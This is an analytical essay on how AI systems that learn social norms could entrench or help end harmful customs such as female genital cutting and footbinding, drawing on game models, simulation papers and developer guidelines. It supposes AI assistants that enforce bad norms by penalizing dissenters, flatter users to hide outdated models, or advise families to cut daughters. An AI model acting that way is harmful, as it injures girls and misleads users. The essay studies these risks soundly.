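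An AI that identified which steps help an arrow fly would skip smoking the feathers, which would break the Awá's rules. If it copied every step, it would follow the rules without identifying which steps the hunt depended on.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule important if obeying it directly benefits someone else, as with a speed limit, and silly if obeying it has no direct material effect on anyone else, as with a dress code. The people who follow silly rules may not consider them silly. In their model, silly rules help people decide whether to stay in a group. People want to stay only if bystanders will punish those who break the important rules, and they find out by watching what bystanders do. If nine in ten interactions involve silly rules, members get ten times as many chances to watch as they would from important rules alone.

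The researchers simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members for each setting. In one test, 60% of members were punishers, enough to make staying worthwhile, but members were very unsure how many there were. When showing that one was a punisher was only a very small burden, about three quarters of groups survived if 90% of their interactions involved silly rules. Groups with fewer silly rules survived less often and lost most of their members. In another test, only 40% were punishers, too few to make staying worthwhile, and groups with many silly rules broke up sooner. But when members already had a good idea of how many punishers there were, extra silly rules only added to their burden and made groups more likely to collapse.

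Raphael Köster and colleagues found a related benefit in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022). Their simulated agents learned by trial and error to forage for berries. One kind was poisonous, but the harm came later, so the agents had trouble connecting it with the berry. They learned to avoid the poisonous kind better when other agents punished anyone who ate it. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry improved the agents' overall results by giving them more practice in enforcing rules.

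An observer who saw only the punishments in that simulation could not have told which berry was poisonous. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe two mistakes an AI might make for this reason. It might expect silly rules to vary as little from place to place as important ones. It might also treat all enforced rules as equally valuable, which does little harm until following them all becomes very burdensome and it has to choose.

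Footbinding fits neither category, because a mother who follows the rule injures her daughter. An AI that looked for rules affecting other people would class footbinding with speed limits. If it looked for rules that benefit other people, it might class footbinding with dress codes and follow it as a harmless custom. To recognize the norm as harmful, the AI would need to know what happens to the girls, which it can't learn from sanctions. Severe punishment doesn't show that a rule is valuable either, because Boyd and Richerson showed that punishment can stabilize a useless rule, and some people may punish others only to hide their own doubts.

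### From predicting a norm to enforcing it

An AI that has learned a norm can use it to predict how people will behave, advise them, guide its own actions or penalize people who break it. The marriage game helps show how these uses affect a bad equilibrium differently. As before, a marriage is worth 10 to a family, cutting a daughter lowers the family's payoff by 2, and a family does better by stopping once fewer than 60% of the others cut. The AI roles below are invented examples.

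An accurate prediction can help end a bad norm. Suppose 55% of families cut but everyone believes 80% do. A family that acts on this belief expects a payoff of 6 from cutting and 2 from stopping, so it cuts. If an AI gives it the correct figure, it expects 3.5 from cutting and 4.5 from stopping, so it stops. The Saudi men who saw their neighbors' actual answers to an anonymous survey received a similar correction. But a system that learned only from public behavior might have guessed too low, as most of the men did.

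An AI assistant can give each family advice that serves its interests and still leave all families worse off. Where everyone cuts, a family gets 8 by cutting and 0 by stopping, so each family's assistant, if designed to serve that family, should recommend cutting. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it also takes account of everyone else it affects. These assistants have only direct alignment, because each family that takes the advice makes it harder for the others to stop. They also treat the parents as the operator, although the daughter bears the injury. Korinek and Balwit think social alignment requires both enforcing existing norms on those who develop and operate AI and designing new norms for the systems themselves, but in the marriage game, enforcing the existing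 norm would make things worse.

An AI that follows a norm in its own actions adds to the number of followers. Suppose automated matchmakers represent a quarter of families and keep demanding cut brides, whatever those families now want. To bring the overall share demanding cut brides down to 60%, about 53% of the remaining families would have to stop together, compared with 40% of all families without the matchmakers. If the matchmakers represented more than 60% of families, a family that stopped would be worse off even if every family wanted to stop.

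Penalties have the most direct effect. Suppose an AI has learned the old norm and imposes a penalty of 4 on any family that doesn't cut, perhaps by warning others against that family. Not cutting is now worth 10(1 − *p*) − 4, where *p* is the share of families that cut, and cutting is still worth 10*p* − 2. The two are equal when *p* is 40%, so more than 60% of families have to stop together for not cutting to be the better choice.

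An AI could also treat any difference in practice between families as inappropriate. If it imposes a penalty of 10 on both families whenever a cutting family meets a non-cutting one, cutting is worth 10*p* − 2 − 10(1 − *p*) and not cutting is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p*. These are equal when *p* is 55%.

| | No AI | Penalty of 4 for not cutting | Penalty of 10 for each mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff if all families cut | 8 | 8 | 8 |
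| Payoff if none do | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Payoff to a family that stops alone | 0 | −4 | −10 |
| Tipping point (share that cut) | 60% | 40% | 55% |
| Share that has to stop together | 40% | 60% | 45% |
| Payoff to everyone at the tipping point | 4 | 2 | −1 |

When the AI penalizes families for not cutting, each family gets 6 if nobody cuts and 8 if everybody does. The custom would otherwise leave families worse off, but they are better off with it as long as the penalty remains. Someone studying their welfare during that time might conclude that the norm serves them well.

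Random deviation favors the better practice in the original game, but it favors the harmful one once the penalty also pushes the tipping point below 50%. If twenty families each deviate one year in ten, the penalty lowers the chance that, in a given year, enough of them stop together to shift the group to the better practice, from about 1 in 17,000 to about 1 in 250 million.

The penalty for mismatches looks fairer because it would protect a community that had given up cutting as well as one that hadn't. But where everyone cuts, it raises the loss to a family that stops alone from 8 to 18. It also reduces the advantage of not cutting. Without the penalty, it takes 40% of families to end universal cutting and 60% to end universal non-cutting. With it, the figures are 45% and 55%. A larger penalty would push both closer to 50%, until the two practices were almost equally hard to leave.

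AI systems already sanction people mildly. Leibo and colleagues note that chatbots refuse requests, challenge what users say and sometimes lecture them. They suggest that an AI companion should represent the norms of the wider society and lightly correct a user who breaks them, because a companion that echoed a user's extremist jokes could help radicalize him. That makes sense when society's norms are better than the user's. But in a village where nearly every family practices female genital cutting, a companion designed this way would correct a mother who wants to stop.

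Leibo and colleagues are wary of giving machines the power to sanction people. They say it would require a robust system for deciding what to sanction, and they dislike the idea of a government ordering chatbots to make people more polite. They also describe a bandwagon effect among humans, in which people sanction what they think others would sanction, and each sanction gives their neighbors more evidence that the behavior deserves it. An AI that learned from a community's criticism and then criticized people would add to that evidence, and it could later learn from criticism it had influenced.

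### Assistants that hold people to their past values

Even an AI that never penalizes anyone could slow a norm's decline if it learned what people valued in the past and kept drawing them back to it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. It represents a person's values as a point *V* in a space that has 60 dimensions in most of the simulations. In the same space, *M* is the assistant's model of those values, and *E* is the set of values that would serve the person best in current conditions.

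At each step, the assistant moves its model part of the way toward the person's values:

new *M* = *M* + λ(*V* − *M*)

The person's values change too:

new *V* = *V* + random exploration + *g*(*N* − *V*) + α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

Here *N* is the average of the neighbors' values, and *g* is the strength of their influence. The number *w* measures how quickly people learn from experience what suits current conditions. The number α measures how strongly the assistant pulls people toward its picture of them, which is always somewhat out of date. The researchers call α "alignment strength", although they note that this use of the term is unusual.

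Suppose that conditions change steadily, so *E* moves a distance *v* at each step. Leaving out exploration and differences between neighbors, the person ends up trailing *E* by

(α + λ)/(λ*w*) × *v*.

The default settings are λ = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05. With no influence from the assistant (α = 0), the lag is 0.1/0.005 = 20 times the drift per step. With the default α of 0.1, it is 0.2/0.005 = 40 times. People therefore hold values that suited conditions 40 steps earlier instead of 20, and the assistant's model is another 10 steps behind them.

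The assistant also acts on the person's behalf, so Theorem 4.1 of the paper concerns their combined error. It states that under steady drift this error always grows as α grows, so any fixed amount of influence does some harm within the model. The assumptions nearly guarantee this result, because the assistant knows only the person's past values and can only pull the person toward them. Telling people how conditions have changed might reduce the lag, but the assistant in the basic model can't do this.

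People in the model have little reason to stop using an assistant that holds them back, because they judge it by how closely it matches them. Under steady drift, the distance between a person and the assistant's model is *v*/λ, regardless of α. At the default speed of 0.002 per step, this distance is 0.02, and the paper's formula has people use the assistant more than 99% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap and add that flattery would make it worse by hiding how far the assistant's model had fallen behind.

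The model also assumes that *E* always moves in a good direction. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that conditions could change for the worse, for example if human rights protections erode, and that a pull toward older values might then protect people. Assistants that kept families close to their earlier values would have slowed the spread of footbinding through China, which took centuries, as well as its later abandonment.

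The basic model has only one best set of values for each person, so it has no bad equilibrium like universal cutting. If conditions stop changing, the assistant's model catches up with the person, its pull vanishes, and it has no effect on where people finally settle. Tomašev and colleagues prove that the effects of any temporary shock die out, yet they describe one simulated population as trapped after a sudden change, when α was 0.5. The change came at step 30, and the population was still recovering, slowly, when the simulation ended at step 150. A rough calculation from their equations, using the default settings, suggests that about 37% of the gap was still open at that point, compared with 6% when α was 0.1, and that half of what remained would have closed in about another 89 steps.

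In an extension of the model, people's values also shape the conditions they live in, as they do with real norms. Institutions respond to public opinion, so people who lag behind also slow their institutions down, an effect the researchers call double stagnation. If institutions respond to opinion as fast as people learn from experience, then under the default settings change proceeds at half its outside pace without AI influence, and at a third of it when α is 0.1. Even then, society keeps moving in the same direction.

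A delay in an AI's estimate can let a bad norm recover after a community has passed the tipping point for abandoning it. Suppose that every family in the marriage game cuts and then 45% of them stop together. Only 55% still cut, which is below the 60% tipping point, so the rest should follow. But if families learn the cutting rate from an AI that moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward the true figure each year, as the assistants do at the default setting, it reports 95.5% after a year, and its figure stays above 60% until the twenty-first year. Families who trust it keep cutting until then, and those who stopped have a reason to start again. If just over one in nine of them do, the true share rises above 60% and the custom recovers. Neither Tomašev's model nor the original game produces this result alone, and it depends on families having no better source than the AI. Neighbors who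 can see for themselves who has stopped would soon realize that the AI's figure is too high.

### Evidence from language models and their users

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Tianyi Qiu and colleagues describe a similar feedback loop, in which language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users and then learn from what those users write. They suggest that this could reduce the diversity of beliefs and entrench false ones. They tested the idea in simulations and in records of real conversations with GPT models, where they found sudden, lasting drops in diversity after new versions came out. These drops are consistent with the loop, but a new version can also attract different users or lead people to use it for different tasks. Less varied conversations also don't show that any community's norms have become harder to change.

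Language models can form conventions without anyone directing them. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) had models play a naming game in pairs, much like the one Centola's human groups played, and the models settled on shared names. Whole populations sometimes favored a particular name even though the models showed no preference for it individually, and a committed minority could make the rest switch. So if many AI agents deal with one another, they may arrive at rules that neither their users nor their developers chose. But little was at stake in the choice of a name, as in Centola's groups, and these experiments didn't test whether people would adopt the models' conventions.

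There is better evidence that AI systems can change what individuals think. Tomašev and colleagues cite two experiments. In Jakesch and colleagues (2023), people who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model shifted their own views on policy. In Costello and colleagues (2024), short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The second result supports the assumption that AI can influence people, but it counts against the idea that AI mainly returns them to what they already believed. Neither experiment measured whether a community's norms changed.

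Today's chatbots may not follow local norms closely. Tomašev and colleagues cite Durmus and colleagues (2023), who found that a language model's default answers were closest to public opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries. Tomašev and colleagues model the possible effect in another extension, where a developer's fixed principles pull on every assistant as strongly as its user does. Under the default settings, two groups whose best values lie at +1 and −1 then settle at +0.5 and −0.5, even if they have no contact with each other. This displacement is permanent, unlike the delay in the basic model.

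This kind of pull could weaken a community's bad norms as well as its good ones. A chatbot whose answers reflect American opinion is more likely to discourage a Gambian family from cutting than to pressure them to continue. Leibo and colleagues want communities to adapt AI systems to their own standards, partly so that outsiders' values don't dominate. They would leave basic ethical and legal safeguards to the developer of the common model, so those safeguards would determine whether a village's own chatbot could defend cutting.

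## How an AI could respect norms without defending bad ones

Suppose a mother lives in a village where nearly every family cuts its daughters. She is reluctant to have her daughter cut but thinks no one will marry the girl otherwise, so she asks her AI assistant what to do. If the assistant only tracks norms, it will find that her neighbors cut their daughters and criticize anyone who doesn't, and advise her to go ahead. Researchers and AI companies have proposed ways to avoid this, and the history of bad norms suggests others.

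The mother may be wrong that an uncut daughter would struggle to marry. In Senegal and The Gambia, most of the mothers surveyed didn't think an uncut girl would have trouble finding a husband. But in a village that resembles the marriage-matching game, she would be right for as long as other families kept cutting their daughters. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company clarified in August how its assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. That guidance could lead an assistant to question her belief, but the assistant would need local evidence to correct it.

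### Following a norm without enforcing it

An AI could follow a community's norms without punishing people who break them. For example, it would use the local forms of address, but it wouldn't scold users who don't, gossip about them or give them worse service. It also wouldn't penalize people for failing to punish others, so it wouldn't contribute to the moralistic enforcement that can stabilize almost any rule.

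Anthropic makes a similar argument about political power in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how its AI model Claude should behave. It points out that people who seized power illegitimately have needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate. AI could remove this check by doing the work of those who might refuse, so Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help with such seizures of power, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Many customs also depend on large numbers of people to enforce them through gossip and exclusion. If AI systems took over this work, a norm could last after people had tired of enforcing it.

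An AI that didn't enforce norms would have been most useful against dueling. In the refusal game, a moral objector refuses to fight once fewer than two-thirds of the people he deals with would shun him. Suppose AI systems handled his loans and job applications and ignored his refusal. If they made up more than a third of his dealings, he would do better to refuse, even if every gentleman shunned him.

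The mother would benefit less. Her assistant wouldn't criticize her for hesitating or tell her mother-in-law about it. But if it looked for a husband for her daughter and followed the local practice of treating only cut girls as marriageable, it would add to the pressure on other families even though it penalized no one. If she asked it to arrange the cutting, following the norm would mean helping to injure a child.

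An AI that never enforces norms also gives no support to good ones, such as the rule against eating poisonous berries in Köster and colleagues' simulation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a 2024 paper by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, suggests that AI systems should comply with cooperative norms and perhaps enforce them. Not enforcing is a sensible default when an AI can't tell whether a norm is good, but it doesn't help when following the norm is itself harmful.

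### Asking people privately and publishing the totals

If many families in the village use the same assistant, it could ask each of them privately what they think and publish only the totals. Bursztyn and colleagues did something similar with the Saudi men, as did La Ferrara and colleagues in Somalia. For this mother, the most useful question is whether parents would let a son marry an uncut woman. If 60% of the families her daughter might marry into say yes, the girl has plenty of possible husbands.

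In a small village, even a total can expose people. If the assistant reports that two families out of thirty would accept an uncut bride, the neighbors may try to work out which two. To prevent this, each parent could secretly flip a coin, answer truthfully on heads, and say "yes" on tails. If 130 of 200 parents say yes, about 100 of them said it because they flipped tails. The other 30 or so are among the roughly 100 who answered truthfully, so about 30% of parents would accept an uncut bride. A yes doesn't prove that any particular parent would. The coin flips also make the estimate less precise, and with 200 parents the true figure could easily be 13 percentage points higher or lower.

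Publishing totals doesn't help when people sincerely support the norm. In a village like those in the Senegambian survey, where hardly any women were going along with cutting against their will, the mother and anyone else with doubts would learn that they were almost alone. The organizers in Somalia avoided this problem by not holding a vote on the milder form of cutting, which was popular. But people would stop trusting an assistant that published only the results that favored reform, and Anthropic counts selective emphasis as deception. The assistant would have to choose its questions and promise to publish the results before it knew them.

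A poll of parents also leaves out the girls.

### Rules that everyone affected could accept

Contractualism is the view that a rule is justified if the people it affects could agree to it under fair conditions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose it as a basis for AI alignment. They object to the common practice of pooling many people's preferences and weighting them equally, because a majority that doesn't notice a harm can then outvote the people who suffer it. They suggest giving more weight to the people a harm affects most, or even all the weight to the person with the strongest objection. If people haven't agreed on a rule, an AI could follow one they would accept.

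*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to approximate such an agreement. An AI could bring people together to negotiate, or simulate the negotiation from what it knows about them. With less effort, it could ask what would happen if everyone followed a rule (universalization), or apply a rule from an earlier agreement. Levine and colleagues want AI systems to save the slower methods for unusual cases and high stakes.

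Under universalization, not cutting is clearly the better rule in the marriage game, because every family gains if all of them follow it.

For simulated negotiations, Levine and colleagues suggest scoring each arrangement by its Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash. The AI estimates how much each person gains compared with having no agreement, then multiplies the gains together:

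Δ*u*₁ × Δ*u*₂ × … × Δ*u*ₙ

Here Δ*u*₁ is the first person's gain, and so on for all *n* people. An arrangement in which someone gains almost nothing scores badly even if everyone else gains a lot.

Unlike the marriage game, this method can count the daughter separately from her parents. It can also include an older woman who gains authority from the custom. In the invented example below, everyone gets 0 if they reach no agreement.

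| Arrangement | Parents | Daughter | Older woman | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All families cut | 8 | 2 | 5 | 80 |
| No families cut | 10 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| No families cut, and older women lead a new rite | 10 | 10 | 6 | 600 |

Ending the custom scores higher than keeping it, but this depends on the starting point. If the AI measures gains from the present custom instead, the older woman loses 4 when cutting stops, so stopping no longer benefits everyone. The new rite would win her over, much as the alternative rites in Kenya are meant to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that mutual benefit isn't always possible and mention compensating people as a fair solution. They also discuss theories in which bargaining must start from a fair position, but the formula can't determine what is fair, so someone has to decide whether the older woman is entitled to keep authority she gained from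 injuring girls.

Contractualism would have been most useful against footbinding, because a simulated negotiation can include a six-year-old whose objections her parents would ignore. But the simulation depends on how accurately the AI represents each person's views. If it had learned Saudi men's views from what they said in public, it would have wrongly simulated men who objected to their wives working. Giving extra weight to the people most affected could also help preserve a harmful norm, because cut women in West Africa were more likely than uncut women in the same household to support cutting.

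On this approach, the assistant could tell the mother that a fair agreement would end the custom and explain why. She would still have to decide what to do while her neighbors continued it, because a hypothetical agreement would not improve her daughter's chances of marrying.

Levine and colleagues tested whether prompts could make language models reason in these ways. They wrote 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file when it can't reach the collaborator who owns it. Following the usual rule was right in half the cases, while in the other half breaking it would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects.

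All four models got almost all the easy cases right. On the hard ones, they did badly when told to rely on rules and were nearly always right when told to simulate a negotiation, but simulating required much longer answers. When they were told to choose a method for each case, their accuracy and answer length fell in between.

The researchers chose the correct answers themselves, based on what a negotiation would produce, so the experiment partly tested whether models could apply the theory when told to. None of the hard cases was like cutting, where someone who benefits from the rule may refuse to give it up.

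### A limit on harm

Developers can also set limits that no user or community can remove. Levine and colleagues think people should be able to steer their own AI agents, but not make them harm others severely or permanently. Such a limit would have ruled out helping with footbinding, no matter how many families approved of it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes "red-line principles", which state that human safety and human rights are paramount to the company's mission. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, lists preventing serious harm to users or others among the company's goals. But OpenAI wants its models to follow a chain of command, which ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, rather than pursue the good of humanity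 on their own initiative. This is partly because the company values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. None of the main changes OpenAI listed for the August 2026 edition concerned local customs.

Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgment. It sets seven absolute prohibitions, including one on helping people make biological weapons, but none of them covers genital cutting. In other cases, Claude should consider how severe and reversible a harm is, whether anyone has consented to it, how vulnerable the people involved are, and whether Claude would cause it directly. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate safety codes that protect other people. It also recognizes that cultures may differ on what is appropriate for sensitive subjects, and it doesn't want Claude to moralize when nobody has asked for ethical guidance.

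These considerations count against helping the mother arrange the cutting, because the injury is severe and permanent and her daughter can't consent. But they don't require Claude to refuse to discuss it. Anthropic suggests imagining a thousand people who send the same message and choosing the best response for all of them. Many parents who ask this question presumably have doubts, and a refusal would send them back to neighbors who have no doubts. Claude would do better to explain the medical risks and question whether the girl would be unable to marry without it. Anthropic also prefers that Claude raise concerns or decline a task rather than take drastic action on its own, so Claude would not normally report the mother to the police, even where cutting is illegal.

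OpenAI appeals to human rights, which gives critics an outside standard to check its models against. Anthropic leaves much of its ethical language undefined, and Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, recommend basing these terms on human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The West African court's ruling against Sierra Leone suggests that this would help with female genital cutting. It wouldn't settle every dispute, because opponents of the Gambian ban also appeal to rights.

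A limit on severe harm handles dueling less well. Both men accept the risk, so an AI that respects adults' choices might help arrange the duel. But a man who would lose his credit and his friends if he refused hasn't consented very freely.

The limit can also do harm if developers apply it too rigidly. Suppose a Somali mother has decided to have her daughter cut and asks whether Sunna cutting is less dangerous than infibulation. A truthful answer could spare the girl serious complications, but it could also make the milder form seem acceptable. Anthropic acknowledges that the line between reducing harm and facilitating it can be unclear.

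### Keeping up with change and protecting dissent

An assistant with out-of-date information can keep a custom going after many families have given it up. In the earlier example, the AI's estimate took twenty-one years to fall below the tipping point. If the estimate had moved halfway toward the true cutting rate each year, instead of a tenth of the way, the fall would have taken four years.

This is one reason Tomašev and colleagues favor AI systems that adapt as people's values change. They also cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's view that a person whose values change should give some weight to her past and likely future values as well as her present ones. The assistant could tell the mother about parents like Adama Baldeh, who had a daughter cut and later turned against the practice.

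The mother might change her mind, and cutting cannot be undone, so she has a reason to wait. If the custom collapses before her daughter is old enough to marry, the family's payoff will be 10 if the girl is uncut and −2 if she is cut. Waiting may be hard, since relatives will probably press the mother to go ahead.

An assistant that updates quickly is easier to mislead. Suppose 55% of families cut, and the assistant hears from twenty randomly chosen families each year. If it ignores earlier years, it will estimate a rate above 60% about one year in four. It will also adapt just as quickly when a norm gets worse, so it could have sped up the spread of footbinding. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change may sometimes be morally necessary.

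The assistant therefore also has to protect people who disagree with the majority. It can keep the mother's doubts private, tell her how families who don't cut their daughters manage, and help her find possible husbands for her daughter outside the usual group of families. It can also put her in touch with campaigners such as the Gambian fathers' clubs. Similar help might have weakened the southern culture of honor by showing men that they no longer had to retaliate to protect their property, and helping those who walked away from a fight find others who respected them for it.

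Protecting dissent is least helpful to the people who risk the most by dissenting. The daughter can't leave home, and the mother may be unable to ask the question in private if she shares a phone with her husband.

### Helping people change together

Even if families know that others doubt a norm, each may wait for someone else to stop following it first. An assistant could collect conditional promises, in which each family says privately how many others would have to stop before it would. The assistant would announce nothing until it found a group large enough to meet every member's condition.

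In the hypothetical community of amenable, moderate and resistant families, no family stops cutting without a campaign. If all 100 families stop together, however, enough others have stopped to satisfy even the resistant ones, so conditional promises could end the custom without changing anyone's mind about it. In the community where 30 families would cut whatever the others did, at most 70 could stop together, so promises would reduce cutting from 80% to 30% at once but no further.

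The pledges against footbinding and the joint declaration by thirteen Senegalese villages also helped families change together, but their organizers had to find supporters one by one. Levine and colleagues suggest that AI could help people negotiate or take part in the discussion itself, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also hope it could help people negotiate new norms.

The assistant would ask the mother how many families would have to join her, and whether she would let her sons marry uncut women. If she said half, her promise would take effect only when half the families had joined. In the marriage game, she would then do better by keeping her promise, so nobody would have to punish her for breaking it.

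A promise is worth little if the mother's husband or mother-in-law can overrule her. The list of promises would also be dangerous if it leaked, because it would identify the doubters before they had enough allies. And families could use the same tool to strengthen a bad norm by promising one another to shun uncut girls, so it would need a limit on harm too.

### The danger of imposing values

An AI that discourages a custom may have misunderstood what the custom does. An outsider who saw no reason for the Fijian food taboos might have advised pregnant women to ignore them, which would have exposed the women to toxic fish. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, even rules with no direct benefit sometimes helped a group survive.

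A single AI can repeat such a mistake in many places at once. Suppose 1,000 villages each have their own adviser, with a one in ten chance of misjudging a custom. About 100 villages get bad advice, but they can learn from the other 900. If every village relies on the same AI, with the same chance of error, there is a one in ten chance that they all get the same bad advice and have no one to learn from.

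Leibo and colleagues suspect that trying to align AI could do more harm than good, because it may inevitably involve one group imposing its values on others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a single powerful system designed to satisfy humanity's combined preferences would probably lead to "a tyranny of creator values". Anthropic worries that Claude could have an outsized effect on society by nudging its many users toward its own views. Outside pressure can also provoke resistance, as it did in colonial Kenya. An imam might find cutting easier to defend if he could say that an American chatbot opposed it.

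Contractualists reply that their approach is meant to prevent this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want people to negotiate the norms for each kind of AI system rather than accept a developer's ranking of outcomes. This is a good answer when people actually negotiate, but a weaker one when the agreement is hypothetical, because the developer's AI then decides what everyone would have said. Giving a daughter's interests the same weight as her father's is also a moral position that some communities reject. Anthropic concedes that its approach isn't fully neutral between ethical views, and says it aims for judgments that a wide range of people can feel reasonably comfortable with.

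Deferring to the community isn't neutral either. An assistant that advises every mother to follow the custom makes it harder for any of them to stop. Private polls and conditional promises are the hardest methods to criticize as outside interference, because they rely on what the families want. But they can't protect a girl if nearly everyone in her village sincerely supports cutting. A limit on harm can at least keep the AI from taking part. Developers can make that limit less of an imposition by confining it to severe and permanent injuries to people who can't consent. They would then have to say whether it covers the circumcision of boys, which is common in some of their customers' countries.

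The assistant can also use arguments from the mother's own community. If she is a Gambian Muslim, it can tell her that scholars at Al-Azhar have ruled that Islam doesn't require cutting, and that fathers in her country are campaigning against it. She can judge those arguments without having to trust an American company's moral views.
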